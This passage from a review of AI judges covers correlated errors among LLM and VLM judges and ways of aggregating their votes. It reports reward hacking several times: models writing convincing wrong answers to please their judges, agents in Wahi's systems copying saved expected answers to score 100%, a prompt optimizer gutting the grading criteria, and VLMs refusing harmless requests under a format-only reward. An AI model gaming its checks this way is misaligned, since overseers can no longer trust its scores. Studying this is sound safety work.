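| MNLI (main test) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 94.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 91.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 96.3% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 99.5% | 95.5% |

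Some of the shared errors on the main test are debatable. Of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, 36 came from the third of items on which people disagreed most. On average, 35% of people had chosen the panel's "wrong" label. But ambiguity can't explain the whole result, because the panel still provided only 2.67 effective votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed.

Rewording the prompt or reordering the labels made almost no difference. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the number of effective votes to 1.94, perhaps because their reasoning led them to the same mistakes. Using only the best judge from each family didn't help either. The three pairs of judges with the most similar errors each combined models from different developers, and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

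Human panels did better, with 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the three language tasks. However, Kohli drew ten labels at random from the 100 for each item instead of following the same ten people across items, which removes any tendency of particular people to make the same mistakes throughout. The correct label was also the majority choice of those 100 people, so an error that most of them made would count as correct. Both features favour the human panel, so the true difference may be smaller.

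Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, repeated the test on the same three language tasks with 32 judges and found 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes. They also show that how many people the panel is worth depends on its purpose. The 32 judges were worth 2.3 to 3.8 people for estimating what share of people would choose each label and 4.2 to 6.5 for having varied errors, though varied errors don't guarantee a good estimate.

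### Why counting the votes differently recovered little

A majority vote gives every judge equal weight, so a better rule might recover some of the lost accuracy. Kohli tried weighting judges by their accuracy on labelled items, which raised panel accuracy on the main test from 72.0% to 72.2%. The Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's reliability from the votes alone, lowered it to 70.7%. Either method's best result was on AlphaNLI, where Dawid–Skene closed about a tenth of the gap between the real panel and the simulated independent one.

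These methods help when some judges are reliably better than others, but not much when good and bad judges fail on the same items. Dawid–Skene can even make the results worse, because it assumes that judges err independently. If several judges share a mistake, their agreement makes them look reliable, and the method gives them more weight.

A vote also can't select the right answer if no judge gave it. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured how often this happens when models answer questions rather than judge answers. All 67 models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, failed the same 17 of 330 competition maths problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model based on correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.1%. The effective number of votes is also based on pairwise correlations, so it may understate how often a whole panel fails at once. Some of the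 17 may be errors in the answer key or the automatic marking, which would make every model appear wrong.

Even when one model has the right answer, the others often outvote it. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (Kim, 2026) tested every possible trio from pools of 20 to 30 models on three text benchmarks. In every trio, the best member got at least one question wrong that another member got right. But a majority vote beat the best member in only 10.0%, 4.7% and 0.6% of trios on the three benchmarks.

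### Using the dependence between judges

Other methods estimate how the judges' votes depend on one another. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, borrow a model from physics that describes how neighbouring particles influence each other. If *Jⱼ* is 1 when judge *j* votes yes and 0 when it votes no, the probability of a set of votes, given the true label *y*, is proportional to

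exp( Σ *hⱼ* *Jⱼ* + Σ *Wⱼₖ* *Jⱼ* *Jₖ* )

where the second sum runs over pairs of judges. The number *hⱼ* reflects how readily judge *j* votes yes, and *Wⱼₖ* reflects how strongly judges *j* and *k* tend to vote yes together. Both can depend on *y*. The method learns them from unlabelled items by alternating between estimating the true labels and updating the numbers.

If one judge rejects an answer and two others accept it, a majority vote accepts it. But if those two usually agree about wrong answers and disagree about right ones, their agreement is evidence that the answer is wrong, and the method can reject the answer. If the judges' verdicts depend on each other in the same way for right and wrong answers, the best rule is again a weighted vote, with weights that account for the dependence.

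Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that a method that assumes judges are independent can keep doing worse than one that accounts for their dependence, however many judges there are. In one of their theoretical cases, every judge does better than chance, but as the panel grows, the first method keeps making errors while the second makes almost none.

Balasubramanian and colleagues tested the approach with six judges on three text tasks: deciding whether a passage answers a question, whether a comment is toxic, and whether a summary is accurate. They used ten judges in a later version, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. The figures are percentages of correct labels.

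| Task | Judges | Assuming independence | Same dependence for both labels | Different dependence for each label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 6 | 82 | 88 | 90 |
| Toxicity | 6 | 72 | 77 | 79 |
| Summaries | 6 | 61 | 64 | 68 |
| Relevance | 10 | 82.0 | 89.9 | 91.2 |
| Toxicity | 10 | 69.4 | 78.0 | 79.2 |
| Summaries | 10 | 73.7 | 80.6 | 80.1 |

The gains of about six to ten points are much larger than any Kohli got from reweighting. Kohli argues that no weighting scheme can extract a third independent opinion from about two effective votes, and that this limit also applies to CARE, a method that models hidden influences shared by judges. But Kohli did not test CARE, and reports that it reduced errors in combining votes by up to 25% in earlier work. The effective number of votes describes how much noise remains in a simple average. The full pattern of votes can contain more information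 than that average, and the results in the table suggest that it sometimes does.

The table compares ways of combining votes but leaves out the best single judge, which beat Kohli's panel on three of four tasks. A developer would need that comparison to decide whether the panel was worth running.

Gorbett and colleagues prove that, without labels or further assumptions, it is impossible to tell from verdicts alone whether judges agree on the truth or all consistently make the same mistake. This limit applies even with a perfect model of the dependence between judges.

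Some shared mistakes can be detected without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error. On three text datasets, 8 to 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false, and this check could prove an error rate of at least 2 to 11%. It mostly missed the remaining errors because at least one of the models had answered consistently.

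### Choosing judges that fail on different items

Counting methods can't recover information that the judges lack, so the choice of judges matters more. Gorbett and colleagues tested the usual advice, which is to pick judges from different model families, and found that it didn't consistently reduce the share of false claims that both judges in a pair accepted. They tested 15 open text models using probes, which are small classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activity instead of its written answer. With one kind of probe, pairs from different families had less correlated errors than pairs from the same family (0.26 compared with 0.36), but the share of false claims that both accepted was only slightly lower (8.9% compared with 9.8%). With another kind of probe, that share was higher for pairs from different families (8.9% compared with 8.4%).

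Their formula shows why the benefit is small. If two judges each accept 20% of false claims, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share that both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but replacing one judge with one that accepts only 10% reduces that share to 6.3%. A more accurate judge from the same family can therefore be a better choice than a less accurate one from a different family.

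*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) also found that model family was a poor guide to which judges make similar errors. A Gemma judge and a large Qwen judge had more similar errors than two Qwen judges of different sizes. Letting a second stage replace the original judge's verdict brought the largest gain (10.0 points) where the errors were least alike and the smallest (3.0 points) where they were most alike. This is only suggestive, since there were just six set-ups, but it fits the weak-to-strong results.

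Developers can instead measure how much the judges' errors overlap and choose the panel accordingly. Li, Yu and Li started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two members. The panels' effective size, measured by the variety of their errors, rose by 25 to 56%, and accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 points. The judges they removed were among the six most accurate and the replacements ranked 15th or lower, but the change helped because the strongest judges made many of the same errors. Finding such replacements requires items with human labels, so this method still depends on an outside check.

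### Evidence from visual judges

Researchers have tested only some of these findings on visual judges. The three results from Goel and colleagues, Kohli's count of effective votes and the tests of dependence-aware methods all come from work on text. But Shu (2026), in *Forged Peer Judgments Mislead Multimodal LLM Judge Panels*, found correlated errors among seven visual judges from different developers.

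VLMs also seem to share mistakes when they answer questions. *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared three leading models on questions about photographs. For each pair of models, both were wrong on 32 to 37% of the questions that at least one got wrong. If each model got 20 questions in 100 wrong, this would mean about ten shared failures, compared with four expected by chance. When both models failed, GPT-5 put their mistakes in the same category 71 to 76% of the time. Hard or badly labelled questions may account for some of the overlap.

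The benefit of visual panels is less clear. Koyama and colleagues' combination of five visual judges agreed with human ratings of captions about as well as GPT-4o alone, which resembles Kohli's result. But in *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026), a committee of VLMs ranked first or second in four languages in a competition to find invented passages in VLM outputs. The committee flagged a passage if at least two members did. Requiring three votes lowered its average correlation score from 0.573 to 0.537, which suggests that some real errors were caught by only two members and that the judges missed at least partly different errors.

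A shared vision encoder can cause a judge and the model it grades to make the same errors, which text experiments would not reveal. *VLTest* (2026), a method for finding VLM failures, therefore uses a judge with a different encoder and from a different model family than the models it tests. This precaution is sensible but may not be enough, because the text results show that models can make similar errors without any known connection. A developer can measure the overlap by giving the judge and the graded model the same images with known answers and counting how often they make the same mistake.

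## What happens when a model learns to please its own judge

A count of the mistakes that a judge and a model share describes them only at the time of the test. Training the model on the judge's verdicts then changes which mistakes the model makes, favouring those the judge accepts.

Suppose a judge catches nine in ten of the false details in a VLM's captions, and the ones it misses are mostly plausible household objects, such as reading glasses on a kitchen table. That may be good enough for comparing two finished models, especially if the developer corrects for the judge's error rates. But the same judge can do harm when its scores are used as a reward. Of the many captions the VLM writes for each photograph, some contain errors the judge catches, some are accurate but plain, and some look more thorough because they include an invented object. If the judge scores the thorough-looking captions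 highest, training makes them more frequent. A larger share of the false details are then ones the judge can't detect, so its false-positive rate rises even if its weights stay frozen.

Researchers call this reward hacking. The model raises its score without getting better at what the developer wanted to measure. This doesn't require an intention to deceive, because the algorithm reinforces every high-scoring answer, regardless of why it scored well.

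### Rising approval and flat accuracy

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured this effect with text. In each of two rounds, Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 school maths questions, judged them without seeing the correct answers, and trained with DPO on pairs of accepted and rejected answers. Zhou then tested the model on 1,319 other questions, using known answers that neither the model nor the judge ever saw. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%.

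The model could have scored much higher, but Zhou deliberately kept its accuracy low by switching off its reasoning mode and asking for a final answer and some working in a fixed format.

The gap follows from the earlier formula for the share of answers a judge accepts, with *a* for accuracy and *t* and *f* for the true- and false-positive rates:

pass rate = *a* × *t* + (1 − *a*) × *f*

Subtracting the accuracy from both sides gives

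gap = (1 − *a*) × *f* − *a* × (1 − *t*)

The gap is the share of answers that are wrong but accepted, minus the share that are right but rejected. Before training, the model's accuracy was 0.209, and the judge accepted 0.964 of the right answers and 0.651 of the wrong ones:

0.209 × 0.964 + 0.791 × 0.651 = 0.716

This matches the pass rate Zhou measured. The judge therefore overstated accuracy by 51 points before training, and training widened the gap to 73.5 points. In the run for which Zhou reports both rates, the false-positive rate rose to 0.906 while the true-positive rate hardly changed, so the judge ended up accepting right answers only six points more often than wrong ones.

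Since *f* can't exceed 1, the gap can't exceed 1 − *a*, the share of answers that are wrong. The table shows how close the gap came to this limit in four settings.

| Setting | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, maths, reasoning suppressed | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, maths, reasoning suppressed | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points | 93.0% |
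| Qwen3-4B, maths, with reasoning | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, factual questions | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points | Not given |

The gap was small where accuracy was high. With reasoning switched on, it was small mainly because there were few wrong answers, and the judge still accepted more than half of them. Even a strong model has low accuracy on the questions it finds hardest, which are often the ones a developer wants it to learn from.

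### What training changed

Zhou also had the untrained judge assess wrong answers from before and after training. On a sample of 128 questions, it accepted 65% of the earlier wrong answers and 89% of the later ones, although their number had barely changed, so the answers themselves had become more convincing. The wrong answers it accepted after training were shorter on average than those it accepted before, with tidy working and faulty arithmetic.

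When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval, the gap didn't grow, so the judge's reward had caused it to grow. But accuracy still rose by only three points. With reasoning suppressed, the model had little room to improve under any reward, so its flat accuracy is weak evidence against self-judging in general.

The new wrong answers also convinced judges that had played no part in the training.

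| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before training | Wrong answers accepted, after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model's own judge | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all of which must accept | 43.8% | 55.2% |

The panel's 55% comes from the most favourable of three runs, which averaged 65%. Three judges with the same individual rates but independent errors would have accepted 47%. Correlation between the judges therefore explains only part of the panel's failure, and the rest is due to how easily each judge accepted wrong answers.

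Using the panel's verdict as the reward raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which wasn't on the panel, rose from 56% to 85%.

Reward hacking appeared in three of the five runs in which Gemma-3-12B judged its own answers. In those runs, the pass rate rose without any gain in accuracy. The effect was weaker in Llama-3.1-8B, which initially accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers, so training had fewer accepted mistakes to reinforce.

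Selection can produce the same gap without any training. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and judged them itself. With one program per problem, the share the judge passed exceeded the share that worked by 20 percentage points. When the judge chose the program it rated highest out of 16, the gap grew to 59 points, while the share that worked rose only from 27% to 29%.

### Answering before judging

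Zhou first told the judge to solve each problem itself and reject the answer if uncertain, but it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing, and counted an answer as accepted only if the two matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the answer it was judging throughout.

A judge that truly works independently accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake itself. If *s* is its accuracy on the questions that the model got wrong, then

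false-positive rate ≤ 1 − *s*

Qwen3-4B solved 93% of these problems when it worked alone, so its false-positive rate should have been at most 7%. The 71.9% rate shows that the answer in the prompt influenced its verdict, even though it was told to solve the problem independently.

In the experiments with Gemma's answers, part of the improvement may also come from extra reasoning. The ordinary judge could write at most 256 tokens (word pieces), while the judge that solved the problem first had its reasoning mode on and could write up to 2,048.

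Zhou also used a version of this check as the training reward. The judge solved each problem without seeing the model's answer, and it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The gap did not grow, so the remedy prevented false progress, but accuracy stayed about the same.

The remedy fails if the judge can't solve the task. On the coding problems, committing to a solution first reduced the gap from 38 to 23 points for an 8B judge but increased it from 59 to 64 points for the 1.7B judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

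In the maths experiment, the judge also had an advantage that a self-judge normally lacks. The model got 20% right when it answered without reasoning, but 93% when it worked alone as a judge. A VLM that already answers as well as it can doesn't have this advantage. If it mistakes a reflection for reading glasses, it will probably commit to "reading glasses" as its own answer and accept the caption. Zhou didn't test visual tasks. Cai and colleagues found that telling visual judges to solve the problem first gave limited protection, but they only instructed the judges to do this, and a similar instruction had also failed in Zhou's experiment.

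### Visual tasks with no single answer

A judge can commit to the number of apples in a bowl, a value in a chart or an option in a multiple-choice question, but not to a caption, because two accurate captions of the same photograph may share almost no phrases. The same is true of an explanation of a diagram, an image generated from a prompt, and a choice between two pictures based on taste. Zhou suggests that a judge could commit to grading criteria or tests instead, but leaves this to future work.

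One way around the problem is to test a caption with questions that have definite answers. *CapRL* (2025) describes a reward based on whether a text-only model can answer questions about an image from the caption alone. For example, a caption that mentions a "red frisbee" lets the model answer a question about the frisbee's colour. *CapRL++* (2026) extends the method to video. Both papers present it as an alternative to VLM judges, whose preference for long or short captions a model can learn to exploit.

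This reward favours completeness over accuracy. A caption of the kitchen table that mentions both the blue mug and the invented reading glasses still gives the right answer about the mug's colour, and it loses reward only if a question concerns the glasses. *CCCaption* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning for captions has led to overlong descriptions and severe hallucinations, and proposes rewarding correctness as well as completeness.

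A judge can also check a caption one claim at a time. In *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a strong VLM lists where a caption differs from a reference caption and checks each difference against the image. This makes errors easier to trace but, according to the paper, doesn't eliminate reward hacking. A model could still learn to repeat safe details, hedge its claims or write in the style the judge prefers.

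### Reward hacking with images

Experiments with images show several forms of reward hacking. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. Their simplest reward depended only on the form of the response and strongly favoured refusals. As the reward rose, response quality fell and the models refused harmless requests. A much larger VLM that was not used in this training classified 42.6% of the 2B model's responses and 18.3% of the 32B model's as reward hacking.

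Comparing responses with keywords from a reference answer reduced these figures to 25.5% and 11.9%. Yao and colleagues then added a reward for visual evidence, also based on keywords. Hacking rose at all four model sizes, to 27.7% for the smallest and 14.1% for the largest, because a model could earn the reward by naming objects without using the image properly.

On chart questions, having a VLM check the evidence had the opposite effect, reducing hacking from 10.0% to 8.5%. Yao and colleagues conclude that the reliability of the check matters more than the amount of information it covers. But the two experiments used different tasks. In the chart experiment, the same VLM also checked the evidence during training and measured hacking afterwards, so some of the reduction could come from the model learning to satisfy that VLM.

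Yao and colleagues also show an example in which the trained model answers a chart question correctly but supports its answer with details that aren't in the chart. A reward that checks only the final answer would score this response as a success.

Self-judging can go wrong even when a model's answers are scored by a vote among themselves instead of a written verdict. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B to name the main object in a photograph of a hummingbird. It answered "bird" 21 times out of 32 and "hummingbird" four times. After training that rewarded each answer according to its share of the votes, it answered "bird" all 32 times.

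On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, this training reduced accuracy from 26.2% to 16.2%. The share of photographs for which at least one of 32 answers was right fell from 61.5% to 36.6%. Some of these mistakes are mild, such as answering "bird" for a hummingbird when the test required the exact category name, but the model did lose specific answers it could previously give.

To correct this, Esmaeilkhani and Latecki trained a small add-on to the same VLM to judge answers, using known answers from other datasets. They then scored each answer *x* by combining the judge's view with the vote:

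score(*x*) = log [*P*(yes) / *P*(no)] + *w* × log(share of votes for *x*)

Here *P*(yes) is the probability the judge gives to the answer being correct, and *w* sets the weight of the vote. With *w* = 1, "hummingbird" outscores "bird" if the judge gives it more than 21/4, or 5.25, times the odds of being correct that it gives "bird". Training on a reward based on these scores raised accuracy on ImageNet-A to 36.9%.

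The method also beat voting on four visual question sets that were not used to train the judge. A judge built from the model it grades can therefore provide useful rewards if it has learned from known answers. But the model trained for only two passes over 500 questions, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would learn to exploit this judge too with longer training.

### A robot that earned reward without finishing the task

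Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) report a visual counterpart to Zhou's result in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*. They trained a simulated robot arm to fit a nut onto a peg, using a VLM to judge from video whether the robot had succeeded. The predicted reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task. The VLM often reported success too early, for example when the robot had only picked up the nut.

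The robot's policy and the VLM were separate models, and the VLM stayed frozen, so this wasn't self-judging. The failure therefore doesn't depend on a judge recognising or favouring its own output.

Their remedy changes only the instruction given to the VLM. They collected three demonstrations of each simulated task, cut them into clips that stopped at different moments, and labelled each clip as a success or not. A second VLM then proposed up to 100 revisions of the instruction, and the method kept a revision only if it improved

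true-negative rate + 0.01 × true-positive rate

The small weight makes avoiding false positives far more important than recognising every success. A missed success slows learning, but a false one can teach the robot to stop halfway. With this weight, an instruction that makes the judge never report success still scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01. To avoid settling on such an instruction, Gumbsch and colleagues ran the search ten times and kept the best result.

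In a can-moving task, the false-positive rate fell from 26.1% to 0%, but the true-positive rate also fell, from 100% to 68.8%. These figures come from the same demonstrations that guided the search, so they probably overstate the VLM's accuracy on new videos. One revised instruction described a blue stick as red, apparently because the VLM perceived it that way, and such wording might not work under different lighting.

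The robots' actual performance is better evidence. Policies trained with the revised instructions succeeded more often across a range of simulated tasks. On a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot, the policy did about as well as one trained with a hand-written test of success. The demonstrations and their labels, which people had to provide only once per task, served as the outside check.

### A small share of known answers

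Zhou's model gained no accuracy, but other self-judging models improve for a while first. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the same collection of school maths questions and let it write out its solutions. The reward was

log *P*("yes")

where *P* is the probability that the model, acting as its own judge, answers "yes" when asked whether its solution is correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%, almost matching a version trained on known answers. It made little difference whether the judge was a frozen copy or changed with the model.

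This result is compatible with Zhou's. The model could already solve many of the problems when it reasoned, so at first rewarding convincing solutions also favoured correct ones. Once most solutions were correct, the easiest way to raise the reward further was to make all solutions sound convincing.

When Rentschler and Roberts continued training well past this point, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed. Solutions became formulaic, repeated the final answer many times, or used phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging the scores of four judges, including the model itself, made the reward steadier but didn't prevent the collapse.

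Rentschler and Roberts prevented this by giving the judge the correct answer for a random share of the prompts before asking whether the solution was right. Accuracy stayed stable when they did this for 10% of prompts and declined only slightly when they did it for 1%.

They suggest that the known answers keep the judge's standard of correctness from drifting. The training algorithm, a version of GRPO that subtracts the average score but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, may also help explain why 1% was nearly enough. When the judge outputs "yes" for almost everything, solutions to an ordinary question get nearly equal scores and have little effect on training. When the judge has the correct answer, right and wrong solutions still get very different scores, so a few such questions can influence training strongly. If this explanation is right, 1% might not be enough with standard GRPO.

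The experiment used one model and easily checked maths questions, so the exact percentages may not carry over to images. A visual version would also need known answers for the kinds of image the judge gets wrong. Known answers about the apples and the mug would do little to discourage invented reading glasses if no labelled photograph tested for them.

### Computing the right answer by program

For some images, a program can work out the answer to every training question. *VICO* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) starts from images that come with a machine-readable description, such as the table behind a chart. One VLM, the editor, changes the description, and a program redraws the image and works out the new answer. Another VLM, the solver, then tries to answer the question.

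Suppose a bar chart shows sales of 40 in March, and the question asks for the March figure. The editor changes the table entry to 55, the program redraws the bar, and the correct answer becomes 55. No model has to read the new chart to establish this. *VICO* uses three kinds of image:

| Images | What the editor can change | How the method gets the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-drawn scenes of simple objects | The list of objects, their properties and their positions | A program runs the question on the new list |
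| Charts | The table behind the chart | A program looks up the new value; if no single cell holds the answer, the edit must leave the answer unchanged |
| Photographs | Only areas outside the objects that the question concerns | The old answer still applies |

The solver gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer in the right format and −1 otherwise. The editor's reward depends on *p*, the share of the solver's eight answers that are correct:

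reward for editing = exp(−4 × (*p* − 0.5)²)

The editor earns a reward of 1 if half the answers are correct, and about 0.37 if all or none are. The similar reward in *VisPlay* depends on how much the solver's answers agree with one another. In *VICO*, the reward depends on whether the answers match a computed one, so a confident mistake is still marked wrong.

Over four rounds, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on ChartQA, a test of chart reading, rose from 76.9% to 89.1%. Reinforcement learning without the editor reached 83.8%, so adapting the images accounted for a little under half of the gain. Editing only the text of the questions gave 77.2%. On eight other benchmarks, the model trained on charts averaged 64.9%, up from 59.9% before training. The same base model trained with *MM-Zero*, which relies on votes for its hard questions, averaged 60.6%.

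*VICO* depends more on outside help than the loops based on voting. It needs existing questions, answers and image descriptions, and its editor first learned from examples written by GPT-5. The guarantee is also weaker for photographs. For example, an editor that leaves the blue mug untouched but adds a red one makes the question "What colour is the mug?" ambiguous. But the method can tolerate some failed edits. When Lu and colleagues deliberately corrupted 20% of the first round's training data, the model's average score fell only from 66.8% to 66.0%.

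The reward depends only on the final answer and its format, so it can't detect the invented chart evidence that Yao and colleagues describe. Lu and colleagues exclude open-ended tasks. *VICO* therefore works best for counts, chart values and relations between known objects, and much less well for captions.

### Failures in working systems

Reward hacking can also occur without any change to a model's weights. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running systems that improve their own instructions. One model rewrites the prompt of an agent that reviews contracts or code, other models judge the results, and the system keeps changes that raise the score. The account covers only text, one family of models, and test sets of 9 to 100 cases, so it shows what can go wrong but not how often.

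In one set of contract reviews, agents scored 100% on 47 cases because they had found saved results from earlier runs and copied the expected answers. Without access to files, the same system scored 68.1%. A faulty test case revealed the copying. Its expected answer was that an ordinary full stop broke the rules, which no honest review would conclude. Wahi now adds impossible cases so that a perfect score indicates cheating.

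Another system learned to instruct its agent to begin each explanation with standard phrases full of terms that the judge rewarded. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding problems in contracts.

Ordinary software, like a judge's blind spot, can let a model improve its score without doing better work. In a system for rating code from 1 to 5, the model that revised the judge's prompt replaced all the grading criteria with a placeholder. The judge then produced text that the software couldn't read, so the software silently recorded a 3 for everything. The average distance from the reference scores fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system therefore selected the useless prompt as the best.

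Known answers can also cause harm if they are wrong. An error in importing human reviews labelled some unlawful contracts as acceptable. When the agent correctly reported missing tax clauses, the judge marked its answer wrong, and the system deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt. A small set of known answers can keep training from going wrong only if someone has checked those answers carefully.

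Wahi also tried to improve the code judge by rewriting its criteria, but four attempts did not improve exact agreement with the reference scores. Asking the judge for its reasons before its score, with the criteria unchanged, raised agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%. Across the 54 code directories, that is five more exact matches than in the previous round and only three more than with the original prompt. A calibrated model, rather than human experts, also supplied 39 of the 54 reference ratings, so the gain is weak evidence of better judgement.

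In response to these failures, Wahi made fixed checks override the model judge. The system rejects any change that breaks the required output format or tells the agent to look through files.

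## Using today's models to judge their successors

When a developer finishes a new model, the best available judge is often the model about to be replaced. The old model could rank the new model's abilities against those of other models, help decide whether to keep the new version, and help certify that it is safe. The errors that matter differ between these uses. A ranking can still be accurate despite many wrong verdicts if they affect every model about equally. A decision to keep a version may depend on a small difference between two models, and one missed fault can invalidate a safety certificate.

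### Ranking models that all pass the test

A benchmark stops distinguishing between models once they all answer nearly every question correctly. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), by researchers from LASR Labs, the UK's AI Security Institute and other institutions, tests whether an older model can still rank newer ones by reading how they reached their correct answers. The experiments used text.

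The researchers grouped models by the half-year of their release. To rate a group, they chose a judge from the three strongest models in the previous group. They kept only tasks that all three had solved, and only correct solutions to those tasks, so the judge could not rank models by counting mistakes. The judge compared two correct solutions at a time, in both orders, and predicted which came from the more capable model.

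To turn these choices into ratings, the researchers first had the judge compare older models whose abilities they knew. For two older models with abilities *θᵣ* and *θₛ*, they fitted a number *k* to

log odds that the judge prefers *r* to *s* = *k* × (*θᵣ* − *θₛ*)

They then estimated the ability of a new model *m* from its comparisons with each older one:

*θₘ* ≈ *θᵣ* + (log odds that the judge prefers *m* to *r*) / *k*

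If the older model's ability is 1, *k* is 2, and the judge prefers the new model 73% of the time, then the log odds are about 1 and the new model's estimated ability is 1.5. The final rating combines these estimates across older models and benchmarks.

The researchers compared the ratings with the new models' results on harder tasks that the judge had not seen. The table shows the average squared error for 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026. The middle column shows the error when every new model is instead assigned the average ability of the older ones.

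| Subject | Average of older models | Comparisons by an older judge |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| Maths | 1.32 | 0.42 |
| Coding | 2.14 | 0.14 |
| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 0.26 |
| All four | 1.37 | 0.26 |

The judge's overall squared error of 0.26 corresponds to a typical error of about half a unit, while the average coding ability of the sampled models rose by about one unit between the two half-years. Guessing the old average is an easy baseline to beat because new models are usually better. But the judge also had a lower error than predictions from the length and wording of the solutions (0.86) and from separate scores out of ten (1.01). Its advantage over the old average was statistically significant only in coding and cybersecurity.

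The judge's errors did not grow as new models moved further ahead of the strongest older one, which is encouraging for using it to judge successors. In coding, it also beat the old average on all six closed models tested, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, without seeing their reasoning.

The arrival of reasoning models caused much larger errors. In early 2025, judges from the previous half-year underestimated the maths ability of five new reasoning models by 2.1 to 3.0 units. The average squared error was 6.20 for these models and 0.24 for three new non-reasoning models. Hiding the reasoning from the judge reduced the error by only about half. In four of ten cases, covering science and maths over five half-years, the judge failed to beat the old average.

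The judge may also rank models correctly for a poor reason. In one physics example, Kimi K2 Thinking preferred GLM-5.2's answer to gpt-oss-20b's because GLM-5.2's included a derivation. The derivation wrongly gave the sum of two squares, each equal to 1, as 1 instead of 2. The judge mentioned this error in neither of its two comparisons and neither of its two separate scores. The verdict still helped the ranking because GLM-5.2 was the stronger model. But models trained on such verdicts might learn to add derivations without getting better at physics.

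The method uses answer keys to select correct solutions and to measure the older models' abilities. It therefore lets developers use old tests for longer, but it still needs outside checks.

### How many human labels an older judge can save

Ranking is harder when the judge has to decide which answers are right. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions about photographs correctly. Model B gets the same 80 right and five more, while model C gets the same 80 right and 15 more. If the judge marks both against its own answers, B scores 95 and C scores 85, because the judge marks a model wrong on every question that the model gets right and the judge gets wrong.

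*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that this reversal always happens on yes-or-no questions if each graded model correctly answers every question that the judge does. Real models do not fully meet this condition, but the problem also occurs in practice. Using Llama 3 70B's answers as the answer key for the MMLU benchmark of exam questions badly scrambled the ranking of ten leading models, even though Llama 3 70B had answered 79% of the questions correctly.

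A developer can correct the judge by having people label a random sample of the answers. With 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the simplest estimate of the new model's accuracy is

average verdict on unlabelled answers + average of (label − verdict) on labelled answers

The second term measures the judge's bias on this particular model and removes it. A refined version gives the judge less weight when its verdicts carry little information.

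Dorner and colleagues prove that the judge can at most halve the number of human labels needed if its verdicts are correct at least half the time but no more often than the new model's answers are. This limit holds even with unlimited verdicts from the judge. The theorem assumes that each answer is either right or wrong, that people label a random sample, and that the estimate must be unbiased whatever errors the judge makes.

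To see where the limit comes from, divide the model's answers into those the judge accepts and those it rejects. If *r* is the share of right answers in a group, and *a* is the model's overall accuracy, then

labels needed with the judge / labels needed without it = average of *r*(1 − *r*) over all answers / *a*(1 − *a*)

The judge helps most when one group contains only right answers and the other only wrong ones, because *r*(1 − *r*) is then zero in both.

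Suppose a new model is right 90% of the time, and a developer would normally use 1,000 human labels to measure this. Out of 1,000 answers, the judge rejects all 100 wrong ones and 100 right ones, and accepts the other 800. Its verdicts are therefore correct 90% of the time, as often as the model's answers are. The top of the fraction is 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0, or 0.05, and the bottom is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. The ratio is 0.56, so the developer still needs about 560 labels.

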